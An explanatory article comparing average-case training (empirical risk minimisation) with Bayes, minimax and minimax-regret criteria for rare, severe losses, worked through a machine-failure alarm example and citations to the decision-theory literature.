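# Training Objectives for Rare, Severe Losses: Minimax and Bayes Risk Compared with Average-Case Training

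## What does average-case training minimise, and what else could be minimised?

A training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm tries to minimise when it fits a model to data. In most of machine learning, that quantity is an average. The algorithm scores how bad the model's output is on each example, takes the mean of the scores, and adjusts the model to reduce that mean. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and a plainer name is average-case training.

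Very different models can have the same average loss. A model that loses 0.1 on each of 10,000 cases has a mean loss of 0.1, as does a model that loses nothing on 9,999 cases and 1,000 on the last. The difference hardly matters for a spelling corrector, but it might matter a great deal for a system that monitors pressure vessels. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, note that a good average does not guarantee resilience to rare catastrophes, accuracy on small classes or decent results for under-represented groups. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) gives finance and medical decision support as fields where a small mean can hide rare, severe failures. Several alternatives to minimising the average are older than machine learning and go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began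 publishing on the subject in 1939.

### Loss, expected loss and the training sample

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) assigned a loss to each combination of a true distribution and a statistician's decision. He also considered a simple loss that is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, and an error rate is the mean of this 0–1 loss. Whoever builds the system chooses the loss, so it may or may not reflect how much harm an error does.

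The standard account of learning from a sample is due to Vladimir Vapnik. In the set-up of Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), inputs $x$ arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a "supervisor" supplies the right answer $y$ for each, and a learning machine can implement a set of functions $f(x,w)$, one for every setting $w$ of its adjustable numbers. The goal is the setting with the smallest expected loss:

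$$R(w)=\int L\big(y,f(x,w)\big)\,dP(x,y)$$

In words, this is the mean loss over every case the world could produce, with common cases counting for more than uncommon ones. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What people do have is a training sample, $n$ past cases with their answers, and ERM puts the sample mean in place of the true one:

$$E(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f(x_i,w)\big)$$

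Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the mean loss on a sample in place of the true expected loss. This works if, as the sample grows, the sample mean converges to the expected loss uniformly over all the functions the machine can choose from. Vapnik stresses that this condition is also necessary. The guarantee covers only the mean loss, and only on new cases from the same distribution as the sample.

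In his own demonstration, a neural network trained by ERM on 9,709 examples of postal digits misread 5.1% of the test digits, while people misread about 2.5%. Both error rates count every misreading equally, although a wrong first digit in a ZIP code can send a letter across the country and a wrong last digit may only send it to the next post office.

### An alarm with a known failure rate

Suppose an alarm system checks machines one at a time, and a fraction $p$ of them are about to fail. A false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed failure has a loss of 1,000, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. For simplicity, the system has no sensor reading to go on, so there are only two policies to compare.

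Never alarming has an expected loss of $1{,}000p$ per check. Always alarming has an expected loss of $1-p$, since every healthy machine sets off a false alarm. The two are equal at $p=1/1{,}001$, just under one in a thousand. If failures are known to occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, never alarming is best, with an expected loss of 0.1 per check against about 1.0 for always alarming. In 10,000 checks, never alarming would on average miss one failure, for a loss of 1,000, while always alarming would raise 9,999 false alarms, for a loss of 9,999.

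The better policy lets every failure through, which some readers will find uncomfortable. A policy that prevents every failure is always available, but it is usually a bad one. *Safe Start* (2026) makes the point that, in optimisation under extreme risks generally, a conservative enough decision can typically avoid the catastrophe almost entirely but would usually be impractical.

With a sensor the same arithmetic applies one reading at a time, and $p$ becomes the probability of failure given the reading. The alarm should sound when that probability exceeds

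$$p^{*}=\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a missed failure}}=\frac{1}{1{,}001}$$

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives the same kind of threshold for a doctor choosing between keeping a patient under surveillance and treating aggressively. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, also find it in lending and fraud detection. They cite an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year probability of invasive breast cancer is above 0.0166. By the same reasoning as for the alarm, that threshold makes sense if failing to treat a future case is about 59 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, so the guideline implicitly weighs the two errors even if nobody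 wrote the weights down.

### When nobody knows the rate

Everything so far depended on knowing $p$, but Wald's theory is about choosing without that knowledge. According to *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005), Wald's 1939 article already contained the main concepts of decision theory, though not always under their present names, and his 1950 book completed the theory.

Write $\theta$ for the state of the world, meaning whatever fact the decision-maker does not know (here, the failure rate). A decision rule $\delta$ turns data $x$ into an action. The risk of a rule is its expected loss when the state of the world is held fixed:

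$$R(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\theta}\big[L(\theta,\delta(x))\big]$$

A rule therefore has a separate risk for each state. Robbins (1951), in a review of Wald's *Statistical decision functions*, attributed the whole difficulty of choosing a rule to the fact that no rule has the lowest risk in every state. For example, never raising the alarm has a lower risk than always raising it when the event's probability is below 1 in 1,001, but a higher risk when the probability is above that. Ranking rules by their risks requires a further principle.

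Suppose the machines come from either a good batch, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or a bad one, with a rate of 15 in 10,000, and the operator cannot tell which.

| Policy | Risk, good batch | Risk, bad batch | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Always alarm | 0.9999 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

One way to proceed is to put probabilities on the batches. Such a distribution over states is a prior, $\pi$, and the Bayes risk of a rule is its risk averaged over the prior:

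$$r(\pi,\delta)=\int R(\theta,\delta)\,\pi(d\theta)$$

At even odds, never alarming has a Bayes risk of 0.8 and always alarming about 1.0. Never alarming has the lower risk until the probability of a bad batch passes roughly 64%. The weak point of Bayes risk is its dependence on the prior. Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, objects that the usual formulation assumes the learner knows "nature's prior", the true distribution of the state, and so is of little use when the learner's beliefs don't match reality.

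Minimax does without a prior. It ranks each rule by its largest risk over the states that are considered possible, and the minimax risk is the smallest value that any rule can achieve:

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\theta}R(\theta,\delta)$$

Majumdar describes it as a game in which the learner commits to a method and an adversary, knowing the method, then picks the state. Of the two policies in the table, always alarming has the better worst case, 0.9999 against 1.5. This holds even if the chance of a bad batch is one in a million, because the formula doesn't include that probability. A rule that chooses between the two policies at random could do slightly better.

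The worst case in minimax risk is the state of the world with the highest average loss, not the single outcome with the highest loss. The highest single loss is often useless for comparing choices. Holland and Tanabe give the example of guessing a draw from a bell curve under squared error, where the largest possible loss is infinite for every guess and so cannot be used to rank them.

Many of Wald's readers found minimax too pessimistic. Robbins remarked that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the statistician's risk, and suspected that minimax solutions as such would be of little interest. His example was estimating an unknown rate from yes-or-no observations. The minimax estimate under squared error pulls the observed rate towards one half, and in large samples it does worse than the observed rate unless the true rate is close to one half. When failures are rare, this pull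 makes the estimated failure rate far too high. After 10,000 checks without a failure, the minimax estimate is still about 1 in 200.

Leonard Savage, reviewing the same book in 1951, proposed a different repair. Regret is the shortfall from the best action for the state that turns out to be true, and the minimax-regret criterion minimises the largest one:

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\theta}\Big[R(\theta,\delta)-\min_{a}L(\theta,a)\Big]$$

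In a bad batch, never alarming has a loss of 1.5 and the best available policy has a loss of 0.9985, so the regret is about 0.50. In a good batch, always alarming has a regret of 0.90. Minimax regret therefore favours never alarming, whereas minimax on the same table favours always alarming. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, prefer regret because it measures the loss caused by not knowing the state and excludes unavoidable losses.

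Average-case training does fairly well when judged by regret. Suppose the operator has a log of 1,000 past checks from the batch in question, and ERM picks the policy with the lower mean loss in the log. A single recorded failure is enough for ERM to pick always alarming, which then has a mean loss of 0.999, against 1 for staying silent. In a good batch, about 9.5% of such logs contain a failure and lead to the wrong choice of constant alarms. In a bad batch, about 22% contain none and lead to the wrong choice of silence. Dominitz and Manski show that, with two actions, regret is the probability of choosing wrongly times the extra loss from doing so. This is about 0.09 in the good batch and 0.11 in the bad one, whereas choosing either policy without data gives a largest regret of 0.50 or more. Manski reports a similar result for clinical trials with outcomes in a bounded range, where picking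 the treatment with the better average in the trial comes close to the minimax-regret rule. So minimising average loss on data can also keep regret low in the worst state, at least when the log is long enough for failures to have a fair chance of appearing in it.

### Two traditions and one ambiguous name

Wald and Vapnik use the same terms but average over different things. Holland and Tanabe point out that Wald's risk is a mean over the training samples a method might have received, while risk in machine learning is a mean over the test cases that one trained model is applied to. They trace the practice of averaging over test cases from the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the late 1950s, through a 1971 paper by Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis on when observed frequencies converge to probabilities. Computer scientists in the West hardly knew Vapnik's work until the late 1980s. Since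 then, minimising the expected loss has become the default in most textbooks.

Dominitz and Manski think that machine learning lost something by relying on held-out data to test models. Such a test checks one model against one population, whereas Wald's framework evaluates how the training method performs across every population that might have produced the data and every population where the model might be used. The criticism is fair, but the framework is hard to apply. Dominitz and Manski concede that the computations are often demanding, and someone still has to specify which populations are possible.

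"Bayes risk" means different things in the two literatures. In *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022), as in much of machine learning, it is the smallest expected loss that any rule could reach if the true distribution were known, with no prior over states. From here on, "Bayes risk" means risk averaged over a prior, and the other quantity is called the "lowest attainable expected loss". In the alarm example, the lowest attainable expected loss is 0.1 with a known failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and no sensor, whereas the Bayes risk of never alarming was 0.8 with even odds on the two batches.

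Mazuelas and colleagues also describe ERM and its alternatives within a single framework. They minimise the worst expected loss over an uncertainty set, which is a collection of distributions that might be the true one. If the set contains only the empirical distribution of the training sample, the result is ERM. Larger sets give distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). A closely related objective, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

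### Rare, severe and unknown

People who worry about averages tend to conflate three properties of outcomes. An outcome is rare if its probability is small and severe if its loss is large. It is unknown if nobody can reliably estimate its probability, or if nobody has thought of it.

Rarity, severity and uncertainty can occur separately. In the first version of the alarm, machine failure was rare and severe, but its probability was known to be 1 in 10,000, and minimising average loss handled it correctly. A status light's flicker that happens once a year for no reason is rare and harmless. Death from Covid-19 among hospitalised patients in early 2020 was severe and not rare: in a Chinese trial that Manski discusses, 25 of the 100 patients on standard care died within 28 days. The effect of the drug pair under test was unknown. Of the 99 patients who received it, 19 died, and the trial was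 reported as showing "no benefit" because the difference was not statistically significant. The failure rate of a newly designed machine with no service history is also unknown, but failure may not be rare, since the rate could be one in three.

### Five ways in which the average can mislead

Average-case training can go wrong for rare, severe losses in at least five ways:

- The loss can misstate the costs, for instance by charging a missed failure the same as a false alarm.
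- The training sample can contain few of the severe cases or none, so that its mean leaves them out.
- The deployment distribution, meaning the cases that a model meets in use, can differ from the distribution behind the training data.
- The people who bear the losses can be averse to risk, and would accept a worse average in return for protection against the worst outcomes.
- Some losses cannot be undone, and a good average over many future cases is worth little to an operator whom one failure puts out of business.

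These need different fixes. Using a 0–1 loss raises the alarm's threshold from a failure probability of 1 in 1,001 to one half, and restoring the true costs fully corrects this. But restoring them doesn't help if the log contains no failures, because weighting zero failures by 1,000 still gives zero. A longer log would help in that case, but not if next year's machines have a new design.

Published lists of ERM's failures tend to be incomplete. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why ERM can be a poor choice: scarce data that leave whole regions of inputs unobserved, noisy or mistaken labels, and deployment conditions that differ from training. These all concern the distribution, and leave out whether the loss assigns the right values and whether its mean is the right quantity to minimise. Holland and Tanabe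 question the use of the mean, but take the loss as given.

In practice the failures occur together, as Hanselle and colleagues describe for reward models, which learn from human judgements which answers people prefer and are used to align language models. Annotators see only a small part of the possible prompts, they disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, and users later send prompts on other topics and in other styles and languages. When Hanselle and colleagues tried a range of robust training methods on reward models and image tasks, the best method varied with the task, the measure of success and the validation data, and a well-chosen combination often beat any single method.

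## How are minimax and Bayes rules related?

Most minimax rules are also Bayes rules, even though minimax needs no prior. The Bayes rule for a given prior is the rule with the lowest Bayes risk under that prior. A minimax rule is usually the Bayes rule for the worst prior, the one under which even the best rule has the highest Bayes risk. Working out this prior shows what someone using the minimax rule implicitly assumes about the world. When failures are rare, nobody may be willing to accept that assumption.

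### Wald's game against nature

Wald treated a statistical problem as a zero-sum game, an idea that *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) traces to the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The statistician chooses a decision rule $\delta$, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the state of the world $\theta$. The statistician's loss, which is nature's gain, is the risk $R(\theta,\delta)$. The statistician may randomize among decision rules, and nature may draw the state from a distribution $\pi$, which is a prior. The Bayes risk $r(\pi,\delta)$ is the average of $R(\theta,\delta)$ when nature draws $\theta$ from $\pi$.

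It matters who moves first. If nature must announce its prior, the statistician replies with the Bayes rule for it. If the statistician must announce the rule, nature replies with the worst state. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\delta}r(\pi,\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\max_{\theta}R(\theta,\delta)$$

The right-hand side is the minimax risk. A prior that attains the left-hand side is called least favourable, because the lowest achievable Bayes risk is highest under that prior. Hult proves in *Lecture Notes* that the two sides are equal when there are finitely many states and the loss is bounded below. If a minimax rule exists in that case, it is a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior.

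The proof is easiest to see by plotting the policies of the operator who cannot tell a good batch of machines from a bad one. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the good batch and the bad batch. Never alarming is at (0.1, 1.5), always alarming is at (0.9999, 0.9985), and choosing between them with a weighted coin gives the points on the straight line joining them. A square with one corner at zero, enlarged until it touches that line, meets it where the two risks are equal, at 0.9990. This is slightly better than 0.9999, the worst-case risk of always alarming. The slope of the line gives the odds on the batches that make up the least favourable prior. This prior puts 64% on a bad batch, the probability at which the two policies have the same Bayes risk. With more states, the square becomes a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the argument is the same.

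### Admissible rules nearly always have a prior behind them

Some rules can be compared without a prior or a worst case. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Suppose an operator with a log of 10,000 checks estimates the failure rate from only the first 5,000. Under squared error, the estimate from the full log has half the risk at every rate between 0 and 1, so the estimate from the first 5,000 checks is inadmissible.

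Admissibility is a weak requirement. A rule that always estimates the rate as one half, without reading the log, is admissible because no other rule does as well when the true rate is one half.

The complete class theorem connects admissibility with priors. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it, so nobody loses by choosing from within the class. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, survey the versions of the theorem. In the simplest, with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives each state a positive probability. A statistician who insists on admissible rules therefore acts as if they had a prior, even if they dislike priors.

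With infinitely many states, the theorem needs conditions. An early version by Wald requires, among other things, a closed and bounded set of parameter values, a loss that varies continuously with the state, and a single best rule for each prior. A failure rate between 0 and 0.01 meets the first condition, but the mean of a bell curve doesn't if it could be any number. Because that case is so common, Wald rebuilt the theory in *Statistical decision functions* to drop the condition or replace it with a weaker one.

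The results for such problems are looser. Reporting a single reading from a bell curve as the estimate of its mean is an admissible rule, but no prior makes it the Bayes rule. It is the limit of Bayes rules for wider and wider priors. Such limits can be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed in 1956 for three or more means estimated together under total squared error. The James–Stein estimator multiplies all $n$ readings by $1-(n-2)/S$, where $S$ is the sum of their squares, and has a lower total risk than the raw readings whatever the true means are. Duanmu and Roy restore the connection by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. If no rival beats a rule by a fixed margin in every state, then the rule's Bayes risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible for some such prior, and the converse also holds.

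A Bayes rule can have a poor worst case even when its prior looks reasonable. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks whose weights have probability distributions instead of single values. They used the prior implied by a standard network of this kind to estimate several means at once. With three or more means, the resulting Bayes rule is not minimax, because the prior's tails fall off so quickly that the rule pulls truly large values much too far towards zero. This problem is easy to overlook when most values are moderate. When Coulson and Wells put a further prior on the variance of the network's output, which makes the tails heavier, the rule became both minimax and admissible for five or more means.

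### When a Bayes rule is minimax

Finding a minimax rule directly is often hard. It is usually easier to guess a least favourable prior, work out its Bayes rule and check one condition. Suppose $\delta_0$ is the Bayes rule for the prior $\lambda_0$, and its risk in every state is at most its own Bayes risk $r(\lambda_0,\delta_0)$. Then for any other rule $\delta$,

$$\max_\theta R(\theta,\delta)\;\ge\;r(\lambda_0,\delta)\;\ge\;r(\lambda_0,\delta_0)\;\ge\;\max_\theta R(\theta,\delta_0)$$

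The first step holds because a maximum is at least as large as any average, the second because $\delta_0$ is the Bayes rule, and the third is the condition. No rule has a smaller maximum risk than $\delta_0$, so $\delta_0$ is minimax. The prior $\lambda_0$ is also least favourable, because $\delta_0$ has a Bayes risk of at most $r(\lambda_0,\delta_0)$ under every other prior.

A Bayes rule with the same risk in every state always passes this test. The minimax estimate of an unknown rate is an example. From $x$ failures in $n$ checks it is

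$$\frac{x+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}$$

and its squared-error risk is $1/\big(4(\sqrt n+1)^2\big)$ at every rate. With 10,000 checks, it is the Bayes rule for a bell-shaped prior centred on one half, with nearly all its weight between 0.35 and 0.65. Nobody who monitors machines believes that about a third or more of them are on the point of failing.

The estimate's typical error is 0.00495 at every true rate. That is 1% smaller than the plain observed rate's typical error if the true rate is one half, but about sixteen times larger if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

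### The alarm when the failure rate could be anything up to 1%

Now let the failure rate $p$ be anywhere from 0 to 0.01, with the same losses as before and no sensor or log. An operator who alarms with probability $q$ has the risk

$$R(p,q)=q(1-p)+1{,}000\,p(1-q)=q+p\,(1{,}000-1{,}001q)$$

The risk is a straight line in $p$. At $q=1{,}000/1{,}001$, the term in $p$ vanishes and the risk is 0.999 at every failure rate. Alarming more often raises the risk at $p=0$, and alarming less often raises it at $p=0.01$, so this is the minimax rule.

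Only the mean of the prior matters, again because the risk is a straight line in the failure rate. If the mean is 1/1,001, alarming and staying silent have the same expected loss, so every $q$ is a Bayes rule with a Bayes risk of 0.999. The minimax rule's risk never exceeds 0.999, so the condition holds, and the least favourable failure rate is 1/1,001. A prior with a 90% chance of machines that never fail and a 10% chance of a failure rate just under 1 in 100 is also least favourable, provided its mean is 1/1,001.

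| Rule | $p=0$ | $p=1/10{,}000$ | $p=1/1{,}001$ | $p=1/100$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 10.00 | 9.01 |
| Always alarm | 1 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Minimax ($q\approx0.999$) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Minimax regret ($q\approx0.90$) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1.89 | 0.90 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the Bayes rule is to stay silent, and the minimax rule has about ten times its expected loss. Like insurance, the minimax rule adds a small loss at this rate to avoid a larger one at higher rates. Compared with never raising an alarm, it increases expected loss by about 0.9 per check if the rate is 1 in 10,000 and reduces it by about 9 per check if the rate is 1 in 100. If these were the only two possible rates, the minimax rule would have a lower expected loss than staying silent once the probability of the higher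 rate passed 9%, but the minimax criterion selects it whatever that probability is.

The minimax-regret rule chooses the alarm probability $q$ that makes regret equal at the two ends of the range of failure rates. If failures never happen, staying silent incurs no loss, so the regret is $q$. If the rate is 1 in 100, always alarming is best, and the regret is $9.01(1-q)$. The two are equal at $q=9.01/10.01$, or about 0.90. This answer is sensitive to the highest failure rate the operator considers possible. If the operator were sure that the rate was below 1 in 500, the rule would alarm about half the time, and with a ceiling of 1 in 10 it would alarm 99% of the time. The minimax rule's alarm probability, by contrast, stays at 1,000/1,001 for any ceiling above 1/1,001. An operator who uses minimax regret therefore still has to judge how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

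### Savage's objection

Savage called minimax "ultrapessimistic", as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts. According to Sadler (2015), Savage's main objection was that a minimax decision-maker might choose to ignore even extensive information.

The alarm example has this flaw. Suppose the operator has a log of a million past checks. If the failure rate is 1/1,001, both actions have an expected loss of 0.999, whatever the log contains. No rule can therefore have a largest risk below 0.999, and the weighted coin achieves that without using the log. Admissibility would rule out the coin, because a rule that alarms more readily after more recorded failures can match it at 1/1,001 and beat it at every other rate. But a minimax operator would still have no reason to pay for the log, because it can't reduce the largest risk.

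Logged data can reduce maximum regret. Without data, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0.90. Over the same range of failure rates, an operator who uses average-case training has a maximum regret of about 0.20 with 1,000 logged checks and about 0.06 with 10,000. When the failure rate is near 1/1,001, the operator can't tell from the log which policy is better, but choosing the wrong one adds almost no regret. Manski describes a rule with small maximum regret as near-optimal in every state.

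The same objection may apply to regret in other problems. In 1992, Giovanni Parmigiani found relevant experiments whose results a minimax-regret decision-maker would never pay to see. Sadler re-examined the argument and found minimax regret more resilient than Parmigiani had suggested.

### Costs that no decision can change

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax with minimax regret, although the two rules make the same choice only in special cases. One is when the lowest achievable expected loss is the same in every state, since regret is then risk minus a constant. When that minimum varies between states, the rules can choose different actions.

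In the two-batch example, suppose the good batch carries a service fee of 1 per check, which the operator owes whether or not the alarm sounds. In the good batch, never alarming now costs 1.1 and always alarming costs almost 2.0. In the bad batch, the costs are still 1.5 and 0.9985. The fee changes the minimax choice between these two constant policies from always alarming to never alarming, whose largest risk is now 1.5 against almost 2.0. Regret is unchanged, because the fee is added to both the operator's loss and the best achievable loss. The Bayes and ERM choices also stay the same, because the fee raises Bayes risk by the same amount for both policies, as it does the mean loss on any sample.

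*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) compares ordinary and counterfactual losses, using examples from medicine and criminal justice. An ordinary loss depends on what happened to a patient after the doctor's decision. A counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened otherwise, for instance by adding a penalty for treating someone who would have survived untreated. Koch and Imai study losses that are a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, because differences in these losses between policies can be calculated from data, given suitable assumptions about how past decisions were made. With two options, every such loss equals an ordinary loss plus a term that the decision cannot affect. ERM, Bayes and minimax regret therefore select the same policy under either loss. Minimax may select a different one, because the extra term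 can be larger in some states than in others and so change which state is worst. With three options, such as releasing, supervising or detaining a defendant, a counterfactual loss can rank policies in ways that no ordinary loss reproduces.

Anyone who uses minimax has to decide which unavoidable losses to include, and that decision can determine which action is minimax. This is a serious drawback when one possible state is a disaster that no available action would prevent or lessen.

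Under minimax regret, adding an option that is not chosen can change the choice among the others, as Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose there is no service fee and the operator may also return every machine to the supplier. This costs 3 per machine if the batch is good and 0.3 if it is bad, because the supplier refunds most of the price of a bad batch. Returning the machines has a regret of 2.9 if the batch is good, which is too high for it to be the minimax-regret choice. But its low cost if the batch is bad raises the regret of never alarming in that case from 0.50 to 1.2, while the largest regret of always alarming stays at 0.90. The minimax-regret choice therefore switches from never alarming to always alarming.

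Chernoff thought this violated a basic requirement of rational choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Econometrics For Decision Making* questions this objection, citing Amartya Sen's argument that satisfying such axioms is not in itself a sound basis for judging a criterion. Minimax regret also has axiomatic support, though only with a modified version of the independence requirement. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that Jörg Stoye found eight axioms that together imply it. In the example, the switch isn't obviously foolish, since the return option shows that most of the loss in a bad batch was avoidable. The practical worry is that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result by adding one that nobody will take.

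### Learning the prior from many cases

An operator with one unknown failure rate may have nothing to base a prior on. A system that handles thousands of similar cases is better off, because the cases contain information about how common each kind is. Robbins showed this in 1951 with an example that *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (Koenker and Gu, 2024) retells. There are $n$ unknown means, each either +1 or −1. For each mean, the statistician sees a single reading, equal to the mean plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and has to say whether the mean is +1 or −1. The loss is the fraction of wrong answers.

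The minimax rule chooses +1 or −1 according to the sign of the reading. For either true value, it errs with probability 0.1587, the chance that the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) describes the least favourable case, in which +1 and −1 are equally likely. The sign rule is the Bayes rule for that prior and has the same risk whatever the true values are, so it is minimax, both for one mean and for all $n$ together. It is also the minimax-regret rule, because a statistician who knew the means would make no errors, so regret equals risk.

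Now suppose that 5% of the means are +1 and that the statistician knows this. If $p$ is the share of +1s, the Bayes rule answers +1 when the reading exceeds

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-p}{p}=\tfrac12\ln 19\approx1.47$$

and its error rate is about 0.04, a quarter of the minimax figure.

Among 1,000 means, 50 are +1. The sign rule misses 8 of these and wrongly labels 151 of the others as +1, for a total of 159 errors. The Bayes rule makes only 40 errors, but it misses 34 of the +1s, about two thirds of them, and wrongly labels 6 others as +1. That is correct if the two errors are equally bad. If the loss understates how bad a miss is, the Bayes rule will miss too many +1s even though it takes their rarity into account. For example, if missing a +1 were 19 times as bad as a false +1, the Bayes threshold would move back to zero and the sign rule would be the best rule for this share.

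In practice nobody tells the statistician the share, but the readings reveal it. The noise averages out, so the mean reading $\bar x$ is close to the mean of the true values, which is $2p-1$. Robbins therefore estimated the share as

$$\hat p=\frac{\bar x+1}{2}$$

and put it into the Bayes rule in place of the true share. With 1,000 readings, $\hat p$ is typically off by about 0.016, which is accurate enough to tell 5% from 50%. As the number of cases grows, the error rate approaches that of a statistician who knew the share from the start. If the share is one half, the rule does slightly worse than the sign rule for any finite number of cases, but this penalty shrinks towards zero. Koenker and Gu put the long-run saving at about 20% when three quarters of the means are +1.

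This works even if the means aren't drawn at random. Koenker and Gu give the general result that when a rule applies the same function to every reading, its average risk over the $n$ cases equals its Bayes risk in a single case, with the actual proportions of the true values as the prior. Robbins said the cases could even be unrelated, with one reading about a butterfly in Ecuador, another about an oyster in Maryland and a third about the temperature of a star. Koenker and Gu find this a little disingenuous, since all the readings must have the same kind of noise.

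Robbins knew that his rule was inadmissible, according to *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026), and he suggested a possible improvement, a full Bayesian analysis with a prior over every possible pattern of +1s and −1s. Later work allows true values of any size, so the statistician has to estimate a whole distribution instead of one share. *No need for an oracle* (2023) argues that doing this by maximum likelihood is itself a minimax strategy for many means under squared error. Most of the literature compares the statistician with one who knows the true distribution, but this paper uses one who faces a harsher nature, and its result shows that a minimax rule can learn from data if the game is set up to reward learning.

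This works less well the rarer the event is. The typical error of Robbins's estimate is $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so reducing it to 5% takes 100 readings, and reducing it to 1 in 10,000 takes 25 million. Better estimators need fewer readings, but a very small share is still hard to estimate from noisy readings, and no estimator can reveal anything about a kind of failure that produces no readings.

### Compromises for a partly trusted prior

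A decision-maker often has a reasonable guess at the prior but doesn't want to depend on it entirely. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed limiting the largest risk to somewhat above the minimax risk, then choosing the rule with the lowest Bayes risk within that limit. This is a restricted Bayes rule.

Suppose the alarm's operator guesses a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but won't accept an expected loss above 2 per check at any failure rate up to 1 in 100. The operator must then alarm at least 89% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.90 per check if the guess is right. Raising the limit to 5 allows the operator to alarm 55% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.60 under the guess. Each unit added to the limit therefore lowers the expected loss under the guess by about 0.1. This rule is also a Bayes rule, for a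 prior that puts about 91% probability on the guess and 9% on a failure rate of 1 in 100. An operator who thinks 9% is far too high has a reason to loosen the limit.

Bayes and minimax rules are special cases of Γ-minimax (gamma-minimax), which Robbins and the statistician I. J. Good both proposed in the early 1950s. Γ-minimax minimises the largest Bayes risk over a set of priors, Γ. The result is the Bayes rule if Γ contains one prior and the minimax rule if it contains every prior. Dominitz and Manski describe Γ-minimax as minimising the maximum subjective average loss, and mention a version that uses regret. Distributionally robust optimisation has the same structure, with distributions of cases in place of priors.

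In the alarm example, a slight change in the set of priors can completely change what an operator following Γ-minimax does. If every prior in the set has a mean failure rate below 1/1,001, the rule is never to alarm. If some means are below that figure and others above it, the rule is the minimax one, even if the set is narrow. This happens partly because the example has only two actions and no data. Acting on the worst of several priors is a form of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, which may or may not be rational.

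Majumdar offers a third compromise, prioritised risk, which multiplies the risk in each state by its prior weight and minimises the largest product. With weights of 0.9 on the good batch and 0.1 on the bad one, the rule alarms about 7% of the time, whereas the Bayes rule for those weights never alarms. The largest product is about 0.147, so the risk in any state is at most 0.147 divided by its weight, or about 0.16 in the good batch and 1.47 in the bad one. Because this limit rises as the weight falls, the guarantee gives hardly any protection in a severe state that the prior treats as very unlikely.

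## Does minimising average loss already count rare, severe losses?

It does, if the losses are the true costs and the average is over the true distribution. Expected loss multiplies the loss from each outcome by its probability, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to its severity. Suppose a system has an ordinary loss of $m$ and, with probability $p$, a disaster with a loss of $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=(1-p)\,m+p\,C$$

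If the ordinary loss $m$ is 0.1, the loss from a disaster $C$ is a million and its probability $p$ is one in a million, the ordinary cases contribute about 0.1 to the expected loss and the disaster contributes 1. Halving the chance of the disaster would be worth raising the ordinary loss from 0.1 to 0.5, because the expected loss would still fall from about 1.1 to 1.0. This calculation needs no special term for catastrophes. If losses add up over a very large number of independent uses, the system with the lowest expected loss will almost certainly have the lowest total loss.

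Expected loss therefore does count rare events. Trained models still often fail to account for them, because the training loss is usually a stand-in for the costs and is averaged over a finite sample, which may not resemble the cases the model will meet.

### Losses that leave out severity

The 0–1 loss is the same for every wrong answer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If a model assigns "person" a probability of 0.1 when the picture shows a person, the loss is 2.3, whether the other 0.9 went to "cyclist" or to "tree". Squared error grows with the size of a mistake, but a flood forecast a metre too low has the same squared error as one a metre too high.

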